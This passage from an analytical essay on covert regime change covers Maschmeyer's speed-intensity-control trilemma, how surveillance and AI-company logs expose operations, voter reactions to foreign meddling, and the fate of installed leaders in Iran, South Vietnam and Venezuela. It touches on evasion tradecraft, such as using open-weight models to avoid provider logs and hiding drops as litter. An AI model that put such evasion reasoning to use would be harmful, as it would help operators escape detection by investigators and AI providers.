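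An AI service adds a risk of exposure if the company that runs it can read what the cell types. If each of the five remaining people has a 6.7 percent chance of talking, a 29 percent chance that the company discovers and reports the operation would bring the total risk back to 50 percent, the same as before AI replaced the other five people.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zürich, argues that secrecy limits more than the size of an operation. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) examines cyber operations as a form of subversion, which works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in an opponent's society or computer systems. Increasing the speed of subversion, the intensity of its effects, or the sponsor's control over them tends to reduce the other two.

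The victim can usually stop a subversive operation once it finds it. In a summary for Lawfare, Maschmeyer notes that a government can arrest or kill the spies in a traditional operation, and revoke passwords, repair the flaws and delete the malicious software in a cyber operation. The operator therefore has to learn how the target works without alerting anyone, which takes time. Hurrying makes mistakes more likely. Aiming for a larger effect means interfering with more of the target's systems, which creates more chances of discovery and unintended consequences.

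Maschmeyer's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, published by the Modern War Institute, examines cases that include Russia's five major disruptive cyber operations in its conflict with Ukraine. It concludes that such operations will have modest strategic value. The destructive program NotPetya shows how an operator can lose control of an attack. Russian hackers released it through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It wiped computers across Ukraine within hours, but it also spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

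Maschmeyer's later book applies the same framework to Cold War covert action, according to Ewbank's (2025) review. The older cases in O'Rourke's list fit this framework fairly well. Paying a few friendly journalists is easy to control but has a weak effect. Arming thousands of rebels has a much stronger effect, but their commanders have their own aims, and some of the weapons the CIA sent to Syria ended up with al-Qaeda's branch there.

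AI most clearly loosens the limit on speed. A model can read a ministry's stolen emails, map who reports to whom and search software for flaws far faster than people can. It does much less to speed up the work of winning people's trust, since a general will not trust a foreign sponsor sooner just because the sponsor read the files quickly. Some delays also come from the sponsor's own habits. A War on the Rocks article argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours because it inherited patient methods from the National Security Agency, not because the technology requires it. If so, faster tools alone would leave much of that delay in place.

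AI does less to increase an operation's intensity, because it cannot supply the armed force that most overthrows need. It can create more false identities for an operation, but each one adds to the risk of discovery. If every fake account had an independent 1 percent chance of leading investigators to the rest of the network, 100 accounts would give them about a 63 percent chance of finding it.

AI could make an operation easier or harder for its sponsor to control. Software has no political ambitions, and using it would reduce the confusion that arises when orders pass through several people with different interests. But a system that holds thousands of conversations at once will produce messages that its operators neither intended nor read. The people who would take power, such as colonels and party leaders, would be as hard to control as before.

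An operator could also use the time AI saves to prepare more carefully, gaining some control or intensity while working no more slowly than operators do now. The trade-off between speed, intensity and control would remain, but it would be less severe, at least until defenders' own software found intruders faster.

Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several key factors in its low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use these operations for many purposes, but that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Replacing a government is among the most important goals a state can have, so on this view subversion is poorly suited to it. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option*, distinguishes three strategies (manipulating an opponent, eroding its strength and overthrowing it) and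 finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. That analysis predates AI agents that can work alone for hours, so it is of little help in estimating how much faster they could make an attack, though speed was not the only obstacle to overthrow.

### How governments and companies find operations now

Meetings between intelligence officers and people inside the target government are the part of a coup that AI can least replace, and they are becoming much easier to detect. Mulligan explains that following a trained officer used to take several teams with vehicles, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras outside the homes and offices of suspected officers now do much of this surveillance. Software can identify a passer-by who brushes against an officer in the street, and the security service can start watching that person at once. Small drones could soon follow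 every suspected officer around the clock.

Recordings also let a service investigate past events. If an officer hides a package and a source collects it a week later, cameras capture both visits, and a search for unusual patterns may connect them long afterwards. AI makes that search practical because it can go through the footage, almost all of which shows people doing nothing of interest.

Mulligan thinks there are still limits to what a security service can check. A spy can pass on a memory card by dropping it in the street inside a paper cup, which looks like any other litter. Suppose the residents of a capital drop 100,000 pieces of litter a day, too many for any service to examine. If the service knows of 200 foreign officers, and each drops something once a week, it has only about 29 items a day to pick up. Because knowing who the officers are gives a service such an advantage, Mulligan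 expects false identities to matter more, especially for officers who do not pose as diplomats. Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold the names of trainees to Moscow. The agency could manage the damage then, but Mulligan thinks a similar leak now could be catastrophic.

Operators who work online leave other traces, including whatever they type into an AI service. OpenAI used such records to link the Latin American campaign of 2026 to Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and closed its accounts. These logs can damage an operation more than a human informer, because they record the plans in the operators' own words and the company can read months of them in an afternoon. The risk depends on which country the company is from. An American firm has strong reason to expose a Russian operation but much less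 reason to expose an American one, particularly if the government is a customer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no logs with an AI company. Mulligan expects careful fabricators of intelligence to use them, since typing invented secrets into an online service is dangerous in a country where the police watch the network. The lower quality of these models need not matter much, as the British persuasion experiments showed. AI companies will therefore mostly catch operators who are careless or do not much mind being caught.

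An operator who runs a model locally hides the writing, but still needs accounts, servers, phone numbers and a way to pay people. Social media companies look for these and remove the networks they find, often too late to matter, as with the Talarico video. How many they find also depends on how much effort companies and governments put into looking. In February 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed warnings to the companies.

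Removing an account does not show who ran it. To work that out, investigators in the public cases have mostly relied on what the accounts did. They used the accounts' earlier posts for the Talarico video and the timing of one fake video for PRISONBREAK. These methods work whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

AI can help investigators search millions of accounts for signs of covert operations, and it can help operators by removing older clues such as repeated phrases and clumsy grammar. It also makes another country's propagandists easier to imitate. The public evidence does not show whether investigators or operators gain more.

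Even good evidence may persuade fewer people than it used to. In February 2014 someone published a recording of two American diplomats discussing who should join Ukraine's next government, and the State Department did not dispute that it was real. Officials could now call such a recording a deepfake, and some listeners would believe them. A government that wants to blame its troubles on foreigners can also fake a recording, which might make it harder for foreigners who are innocent to deny involvement.

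### What exposure does to voters

In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, Tomz and Weeks (2019) measured how voters react to foreign meddling. In March and April 2018, they asked 2,948 American adults to read a story about the 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan either interfered or stayed out. They varied at random what the country did and which party's candidate it helped, and that candidate always won.

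When the country stayed out, 5 percent of people disapproved of its behaviour. The table shows how many more disapproved when it interfered.

| What the foreign country did | Increase in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences if that candidate lost | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
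| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

Funding a friendly party, the usual Cold War method, offended people about as much as changing the vote count, and much more than open endorsements and threats did. A sponsor that expects exposure therefore has another reason to prefer open help, which did no worse than secret help in Levin's data.

The reaction depended heavily on whom the interference helped. A foreign endorsement of the Republican raised disapproval among Democrats by 53 points, compared with 26 for an endorsement of the Democrat. When a foreign country endorsed the Republican or made threats on the Republican's behalf, Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points. Their trust and faith barely changed when it did the same for the Democrat. Republicans showed a similar double standard.

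*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) reports that Americans rejected military retaliation even when the interference had hurt their own party. It concludes that meddling can divide and weaken a rival without the public demand for revenge that an armed attack would cause. This helps a sponsor that wants a weaker opponent, as in the Russian campaign of 2016, more than one that wants its candidate to govern.

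A candidate exposed for seeking foreign help may lose fewer supporters than one would expect. University at Buffalo's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* describes experiments that Tomz and Weeks ran on a nationally representative sample in 2023, in which a presidential candidate asked a foreign country for endorsements, advertisements or an investigation of an opponent. Even when people knew for certain that their own party's candidate had done this, 73 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans still preferred that candidate. Some of the rest would not have backed the candidate even without the request.

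Candidates lost more support if they approached a country such as China or Russia instead of an ally, or if they offered something in return. They lost less when party leaders defended them or cast doubt on what had happened. A denial can therefore protect a candidate even if most people don't believe it, because it gives supporters a reason to stay. The few voters who left were mostly moderates and uneasy members of the candidate's own party, but there were enough of them to change a close election.

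A similar split appears outside the United States. Corstange and Marinov (2012), in *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections*, compared foreign statements that favour one side with statements that favour a fair process. They expected statements favouring one side to divide voters, with that side's supporters wanting closer relations with the foreign power and its opponents wanting more distant ones. Their survey experiment in Lebanon, where the United States and Iran had backed opposing camps in the 2009 election, supported this prediction.

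All these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a real exposure, because every participant read about the meddling and most read it as fact. In real life many people miss the news. O'Rourke cites a poll taken after the 1987 Iran-Contra hearings, in which only 54 percent of Americans knew that their government had been backing the rebels in Nicaragua and only 32 percent could place Nicaragua in Central or Latin America.

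### Operations that continued after exposure

Ray Cline, a former head of the CIA's analysts, thought that a single mishap could force Washington either to abandon a secret war or to fight it openly. O'Rourke finds several cases in which officials ended an operation immediately after press reports and left their local allies to face the government alone. This serious risk gives allies a reason to doubt a sponsor who insists on secrecy.

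But some of the largest operations continued for years after they were exposed. By May 1983 the New York Times was publishing details of American aid to the Afghan rebels and quoting members of both congressional intelligence committees. The United States refused to acknowledge its role even after the Stinger missiles arrived. In the Congo in 1960, American planners continued their efforts against Patrice Lumumba although they knew that people in the Congolese capital and Moscow had discovered the operation.

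O'Rourke calls such operations "pseudo-covert" and argues that denial was useful even when everyone important saw through it. An open admission would have challenged the Soviet Union to respond, while a weak denial let both governments avoid a direct clash. Journalists had no official briefings or safe passage to the war. The president also did not need the approval that Congress must give before American troops can fight abroad for more than sixty days.

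These advantages were greatest when the other side also wanted to avoid a wider war and when the sponsor's own legislature was willing to ignore covert action. Nedal and Schramm measured congressional attention by how often members spoke about covert action on the floor of the House and Senate. They find that even supportive speeches were a burden on administrations, which tried to head off such debates. Afghanistan is their clearest example, since Congress strongly favoured the war and its interest still limited what officials felt able to do.

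Russia's leaders face no such attention at home. In October 2024 undercover reporters from the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă revealed that Russia was paying voters through accounts at a Russian bank. *A Lesson in Resilience* (2025), a report by IFES, an American nonprofit that supports elections, puts the cost of the bribes at about $39 million, excluding online advertising and payments to influencers. That is about $300 for each of the 130,000 people whom police said the network had paid. Despite the publicity, Russia tried again in 2025 through new channels and a series of proxy parties.

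The exposure helped Moldova defend itself, because the authorities knew what to look for, and it did not keep voters at home. The Journal of Democracy reports that turnout in 2025 was the highest in more than a decade. In Romania, suspicion alone was enough to overturn an election result, and the investigation was still going on when Romanians prepared to vote again in May 2025, according to Lawfare. An operation that helps a candidate win can therefore also keep that candidate out of office, even if no one proves who was behind it.

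## What happens after a government falls

A sponsor's candidate can take office whether the operation stays secret or is exposed. The sponsor's gains then depend on how long the new leader stays in power and how far that leader continues to do what the sponsor wants.

### The installed leader's problem

*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) treats regime change as a principal-agent problem, in which a foreign sponsor (the principal) relies on the leader it installs (the agent). The sponsor wants the leader to carry out its policies, but the leader mainly wants to stay in power, and carrying out those policies makes that harder because it angers people at home. Domestic opponents may force the leader to change course, or they may take power themselves and treat the sponsor as an enemy. In both cases, the sponsor can end up back in the dispute that led it to intervene.

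O'Rourke suggests the dispute is likely to return because the next government faces the same voters and foreign enemies as the last one. Most targets were much weaker than the United States, so giving in would have been safer. Those that refused anyway usually had a strong reason, such as the risk that complying would cost them office or leave them exposed to an enemy. In Iran, for example, Good Authority cited a poll during Donald Trump's first term in which 81 percent of people called developing the nuclear programme very important, so a new government might well have kept it.

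Smaller sponsors face the same problem. In 1997 Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu, who had ruled the Congo, then called Zaire, for three decades. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around Kabila, and in July 1998 he sent Rwandan troops home. Within weeks Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him.

Some installed leaders do carry out the sponsor's wishes. O'Rourke finds that these were the ones who still depended heavily on American aid to stay in power, and that opponents could easily attack them for it. Aid was not always enough. In Lebanon, candidates whom the United States had secretly helped won the 1957 parliamentary election, and Washington had to send troops the next year to keep them in power.

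A sponsor is most likely to succeed where most people in the target country already want what the sponsor wants. But in those cases, the government might have given way to ordinary diplomatic pressure, or its own people might have replaced it without the sponsor's help.

In the roundtable by Rovner and colleagues, Ryan Grauer uses this reasoning to challenge O'Rourke's account of why the United States intervened. If a new government faces the same pressures as the old one, a rational planner should see little point in replacing it. O'Rourke answers that states try it so often that their leaders must think it matters, but this does not satisfy Grauer. Leaders may have been wrong about this, as they were about armed dissidents.

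### Disputes, civil war and mass killing

By O'Rourke's count, roughly half of the leaders whom the United States installed covertly later lost power to an assassination, a revolution or a coup. Some of these countries often changed rulers by force anyway, so the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Catastrophic Success* (2021), by the political scientist Alexander Downes, provides one from regime changes around the world over two centuries. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which Downes co-directs, the book finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and does not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely.

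O'Rourke tested similar outcomes for covert operations alone. The table shows how often each one occurred within ten years, without adjusting for differences between countries. A mass killing here means the state deliberately killed at least 1,000 non-combatants from one group.

| Outcome within ten years | No US operation | After a successful operation | After a failed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
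| Militarised dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the state | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

The figures for disputes imply one dispute after 18 successes and 18 disputes after 36 failures. A single extra dispute would have doubled the rate after successes to 11 percent. Failure was clearly associated with later conflict, but the data are too sparse to show that success left relations exactly as they would have been without the intervention.

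O'Rourke then used matching, as Levin had for elections. She compared each target with two similar countries that the United States had not targeted, judging similarity by level of democracy, military strength, distance from the United States, alliances and earlier disputes with Washington. Failed operations still made a dispute much more likely. Her estimate implies that a failed operation would raise a 5.2 percent chance of a dispute to about 46 percent. Successful operations had no detectable effect on the chance of a dispute.

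Votes at the United Nations followed the same pattern. Countries where an American attempt at regime change failed voted less often with Washington afterwards and more often with Moscow. Countries where the attempt succeeded voted much as before, or slightly less often with Washington fifteen and twenty years later, although a sponsor that replaces a hostile government expects relations to improve.

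In the matched results, civil war and mass killing also became more likely after a failed operation, while neither rose by a statistically significant amount after a successful one. The estimated rise in mass killing after a success is still large, from a 16.5 percent risk to about 32 percent, but 24 successes are too few to tell whether it is real. O'Rourke adds that the risk of mass killing depended on whether Washington had been promoting democracy or authoritarian rule. An installed autocrat with little support at home may kill to secure power, whereas elections and courts make that harder for a democratic leader.

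### Countries that were already in trouble

Sponsors may choose countries that are already unstable, so violence afterwards may not result from the intervention. Comparing successful and failed US operations helps test this, because the United States chose both sets of countries. If installing a leader were the main cause of civil war, the risk should be higher after successes. It was about the same, at 37.5 percent after successes and 41.2 percent after failures, and both rates were about double the rate elsewhere.

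When O'Rourke matched countries on wealth, population, ethnic divisions, terrain, political instability and earlier wars, among other things, the extra risk of civil war after successful covert operations disappeared. This suggests that most of the extra risk came from Washington's choice of countries.

This explanation works less well for failed operations, where the extra risk of civil war remained after matching. But most failures involved armed dissidents, and giving a group rifles to fight its government is close to starting a civil war by definition. O'Rourke says that many operations set out to destabilise the target or sent arms to groups already at war. The matching did not account for tactics, so her results cannot separate the effect of failing from the effect of arming people. The matching also cannot capture everything that planners saw. The United States acted only where it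 found an opposition it could back, and a country with such an opposition is more likely to have a civil war than a similar country without one.

In studies of open regime change, the intervention itself seems more likely to affect the risk of civil war. O'Rourke describes a study by Goran Peic and Dan Reiter, which found that regime change raised this risk more than eightfold after a war between states but had no such effect otherwise. They attribute the increase to the destruction of state institutions. Downes found a higher risk whether or not there had been a war, and attributes it to grievances against installed leaders who serve foreigners. A covert coup usually leaves the army and the ministries intact, and O'Rourke's matched successes fit Peic and Reiter's explanation better.

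### Democracy, income and trade

Countries that the United States left alone gained 0.73 points over ten years on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Countries lost 0.79 points after a successful covert regime change, partly because six of the successes were coups against elected governments, and gained 1.51 after a failed one. None of these differences held up consistently when O'Rourke compared matched countries. She also notes that planners seldom aimed for democracy. About 12 percent of operations backed a democratic revolution, and nearly as many tried to replace an elected government with an autocrat.

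*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, published in *International Security*, reports little democratic improvement on average and advises interveners to change institutions instead of removing a leader. A covert coup usually removes the leader and leaves the institutions in place.

In a 2019 study, Dov Levin used the same data on interventions by Washington and Moscow to compare democracies where one of them had interfered in an election with democracies where neither had. Levin found that secret interference made a later collapse into dictatorship more likely, in some situations by 2.5 to 8 times. Selection bias is a serious concern here, because foreign powers prefer to interfere in close and bitter contests, and bitterly divided democracies are more likely to collapse anyway.

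Samuel Absher, Robin Grier and Kevin Grier dealt with selection differently in their study of CIA-backed regime change in Ecuador, Brazil, Chile, Bolivia and Panama. They compared each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to closely match its income or democracy score before the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two afterwards. They found moderate falls in income per head and large falls in democracy, the rule of law and civil liberties.

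This method removes slow-moving differences between countries well, but it works poorly when a crisis begins shortly before the coup, as in Chile. It also measures the effect of the change of government, whoever caused it. O'Rourke lists no American operation in Ecuador, so at least one of the five cases is disputed.

A sponsor's gain is easiest to find in trade. Daniel Berger and co-authors compared the same countries in years when the CIA was installing or supporting their leader and years when it was not. During the years of American influence, these countries bought more from the United States, particularly goods that American firms did not make especially well, but did not sell more to it. The researchers infer that governments were steering their purchases towards American suppliers. O'Rourke found no lasting change in trade, but the two results are compatible because Berger's team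 included leaders whom the CIA merely kept in office and measured trade while the support lasted. Dependent leaders may favour their sponsor's firms in return for protection, for as long as that protection continues.

### Iran, 1953 to 1979

Mohammad Mossadeq's government nationalised Iran's British-owned oil industry in 1951, which was very popular. After the coup that overthrew him in August 1953, the United States sent the new government $45 million in emergency aid. In 1954 the shah's government agreed to let a group of foreign companies run the oil industry and take half the profits. American companies held 40 percent of the group. Iran kept formal ownership, which let the shah say that nationalisation had survived.

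The United States gained much more than oil. Iran joined an alliance with Britain, Turkey, Iraq and Pakistan in 1955, let the United States monitor missile tests from stations near the Soviet border, and later bought billions of dollars of American weapons. The CIA helped set up SAVAK, the secret police that watched the shah's opponents.

The shah was not always obedient. Iran kept selling oil during the Arab embargo of 1973, but that December the shah led the oil exporters in more than doubling the price.

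An installed leader can provoke opposition at home by doing what his foreign backer wants. In 1964, the United States wanted immunity from Iranian courts for its military personnel in Iran, and the shah's government pushed a law through parliament granting it. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini condemned the law in a sermon as a surrender of national dignity, and the government sent him into exile. He spent the next fourteen years building the movement that brought the shah down.

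American officials knew little about that movement. They relied on SAVAK for much of their information and limited their contact with the opposition to avoid offending the shah. In August 1978, after months of protests, the CIA assessed that Iran was not in a revolutionary situation. The shah left in January 1979. That November, students seized the American embassy and held 52 Americans until January 1981.

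Hal Brands, whose case Denison reports, thinks the 1953 coup in Iran was worth it because it gave Washington 25 years of a shah who generally supported American interests. The CIA officers who carried it out also thought it was worth it. War on the Rocks published a similar view in July 2026, that the coup was arguably a success for as long as the friendly government lasted. Those years covered most of the Cold War, when a friendly government on the Soviet border mattered most. Denison replies that the coup fed the anti-American feeling behind the 1979 revolution and so contributed to hostility that had lasted 41 years by 2020.

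Part of this disagreement is about how much the distant future should count. Suppose that the shah's friendship was worth one unit a year for 25 years, and that the hostility afterward does a fixed amount of harm every year without end. If planners discount the future by 5 percent a year, the coup is a net loss only if the yearly harm is more than about 2.4 times the yearly benefit of the friendship. If they discount it by 2 percent, the threshold is about 0.64 times. A planner in 1953 who worried mainly about the next decade could reasonably have approved a coup that a historian who weighs all the decades equally could reasonably condemn.

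The calculation also attributes all of the later hostility to the coup, which is too much. Denison himself lists later American calls for regime change among the reasons for Iran's nuclear ambitions. The operation may also deserve less credit for the 25 good years, because Mossadeq might have fallen without the CIA. A British-led boycott had cut off Iran's oil income, and some important allies had deserted him.

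### South Vietnam after 1963

Ngo Dinh Diem's government depended on American money but resisted American advice. In 1963 its police were attacking Buddhist protesters, and Diem's brother was in contact with communist North Vietnam. American officials let South Vietnamese generals know they would not oppose a coup. The generals staged one on 1 November and killed Diem and his brother the next day.

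The new leaders were no easier to work with. General Duong Van Minh's junta lasted three months before General Nguyen Khanh overthrew it. More coups and attempted coups followed. In December 1964 the American ambassador, Maxwell Taylor, scolded a group of young generals for dissolving a civilian council, and Khanh publicly denounced him. Khanh lost power two months later. Good Authority points out that an installed leader can be violently removed by either foreign patrons or the domestic public. Saigon's generals had just watched the United States stand aside while Diem fell.

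The number of American troops in South Vietnam rose from about 16,000 at the end of 1963 to about 184,000 two years later. Denison argues that the 1963 coup against Diem created the conditions for this, because the war effort needed a competent government in Saigon and President Johnson no longer had one to work with. The war was already going badly under Diem, so some escalation might have come anyway. But the coup did not give the United States the more effective partner it had wanted, and it made the United States partly responsible for the governments that followed.

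### Venezuela since January 2026

After American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the United States dealt with his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of putting an opposition leader in office. The army already accepted Rodríguez, so she did not need American help to win over the officers, and Washington could use the threat of more force to get what it wanted.

Two months before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke (2025), in *The regime change temptation in Venezuela*, warned that the aftermaths of regime change had been chaotic and violent. They thought a leader whom the United States put in Maduro's place would struggle to stay in power. The United States kept his deputy instead, so that prediction was not tested. Days after the raid, Toft (2026), in *Can the US 'run' Venezuela?*, argued that Washington had trapped itself by declaring that it would govern the country.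 In September, Daniel DePetris of Defense Priorities, an American think tank, wrote that the United States was getting Venezuela's oil but Venezuelans were not getting democracy.

A covert sponsor could not easily get the same cooperation, because a state that hides its role finds it hard to threaten military force. It is also too early to judge the result in Venezuela. Responsible Statecraft's *Venezuela blowback may have a long fuse. It always does* (2026) traces later revolutions and dictatorships in Latin America to American interventions in the early twentieth century, and in Iran the shah lasted 25 years after the 1953 coup before a revolution overthrew him. Swaying elections may not bring lasting influence either. Stuenkel and Feinberg's *Trump Can Play Kingmaker in Latin America. He Can't Build Lasting Influence* (2026) makes that argument about Washington's recent attempts to shape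 results in Colombia and its neighbours.

### What AI could change for an installed leader

No published study tests whether AI helps an installed leader survive or cooperate, so any estimate of its likely effects has to rely on the reasons earlier installed leaders failed.

Better information would help most before the government falls, when the sponsor chooses whom to back. Downes and O'Rourke describe interveners who believed what exiles told them. In the 1860s, Mexican conservatives assured Napoleon III of France that their countrymen would welcome an Austrian archduke as emperor. The Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi gave the Bush administration similar assurances before 2003. Both interveners met powerful insurgencies. A sponsor could use a model to check such claims against a country's newspapers, sermons and online arguments with little effort. It could have checked Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's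 standing the same way before the 2026 plan for Iran.

Once the leader is in office, a sponsor could use AI to detect hidden cheating. Software could compare army payrolls with phone records to find soldiers who do not exist, trace stolen aid, or pick out secret talks with an enemy. But monitoring would not give the leader the same interests as the sponsor. The shah's oil price increases and Khanh's quarrel with the ambassador were both public, yet Washington could do little about them, because a threat to cut off aid is hard to believe when the leader's collapse would hurt the sponsor too.

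With AI, American officials might have learned sooner how strong the religious opposition in Iran was before the revolution, though not when Iranians would revolt. Khomeini's sermons reached Iran on cassette tapes that supporters copied in large numbers, and a model could now transcribe and translate all of them overnight. But the sermons would not have settled the officials' disagreement over what to tell the shah in his last months in power, when some wanted him to crack down and others wanted him to share power.

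They also needed information that was not on any tape. The shah had been receiving treatment for cancer since 1974 and had hidden it from Washington, which would probably have needed a source at court to find out.

A new government could also use AI for routine administration. A junta that has just dismissed hundreds of officials still needs to run the payroll, answer letters and draft laws, and software could do much of that work. This would help most where the installed leader is unpopular because services have broken down. It would help less in a case like South Vietnam, where the government had thousands of American advisers but its generals kept overthrowing one another. Foreign software in every ministry would give opponents a new reason to call the leader a puppet, though a government could reduce that risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

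Surveillance would do the most to keep an installed leader in power. Suppose such a leader has a 7 percent risk of being violently overthrown each year, or about 52 percent over ten years. If software that watches officers and opponents halved the yearly risk, the ten-year risk would fall to about 30 percent.

Regime change succeeds in the long term only if the new government lasts and acts as its sponsor wanted. AI surveillance can help the government last longer while making it less likely to comply. O'Rourke found that installed leaders followed American wishes only when they depended on American aid to stay in power. A leader who can survive with cameras and a small police force needs the sponsor less and can defy it more easily. The sponsor could supply the surveillance system itself and threaten to switch it off, but several countries sell such systems, and a cautious leader would buy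 from more than one.

Propaganda for an installed leader would reach people more easily than a foreign election campaign, because the government can use its own broadcasters and perhaps its own chatbots. Keeping people persuaded would be harder, because the leader needs support for years and most of the effect in the experiments on AI persuasion was gone within months. People also judge a government by what it does. Even if a chatbot had explained to Iranians why American soldiers needed immunity, most of them would probably still have disliked the immunity.

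Automated propaganda could help a leader more by hiding opposition than by winning support. If discontented people see only praise online, each may conclude that nobody else would protest, so opposition may not appear large enough for them to join, as Timur Kuran's theory requires. But the leader's foreign sponsor would see the same praise. If its embassy relied on the government for information about the country, it would be in roughly the position of the American embassy in Tehran, which got its news of the opposition from SAVAK, the shah's secret police.

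The automated armies and civil services that Tom Davidson and his co-authors describe would change an installed leader's problem more deeply, because they would replace the people the leader has to satisfy. A leader who had them would have much less to fear from the public. If a sponsor secretly kept control of them, it would also have much less reason to worry about the leader. But a leader offered such an army would have good reason to refuse it, because whoever controlled the machines could remove the leader as easily as they could remove the leader's enemies.
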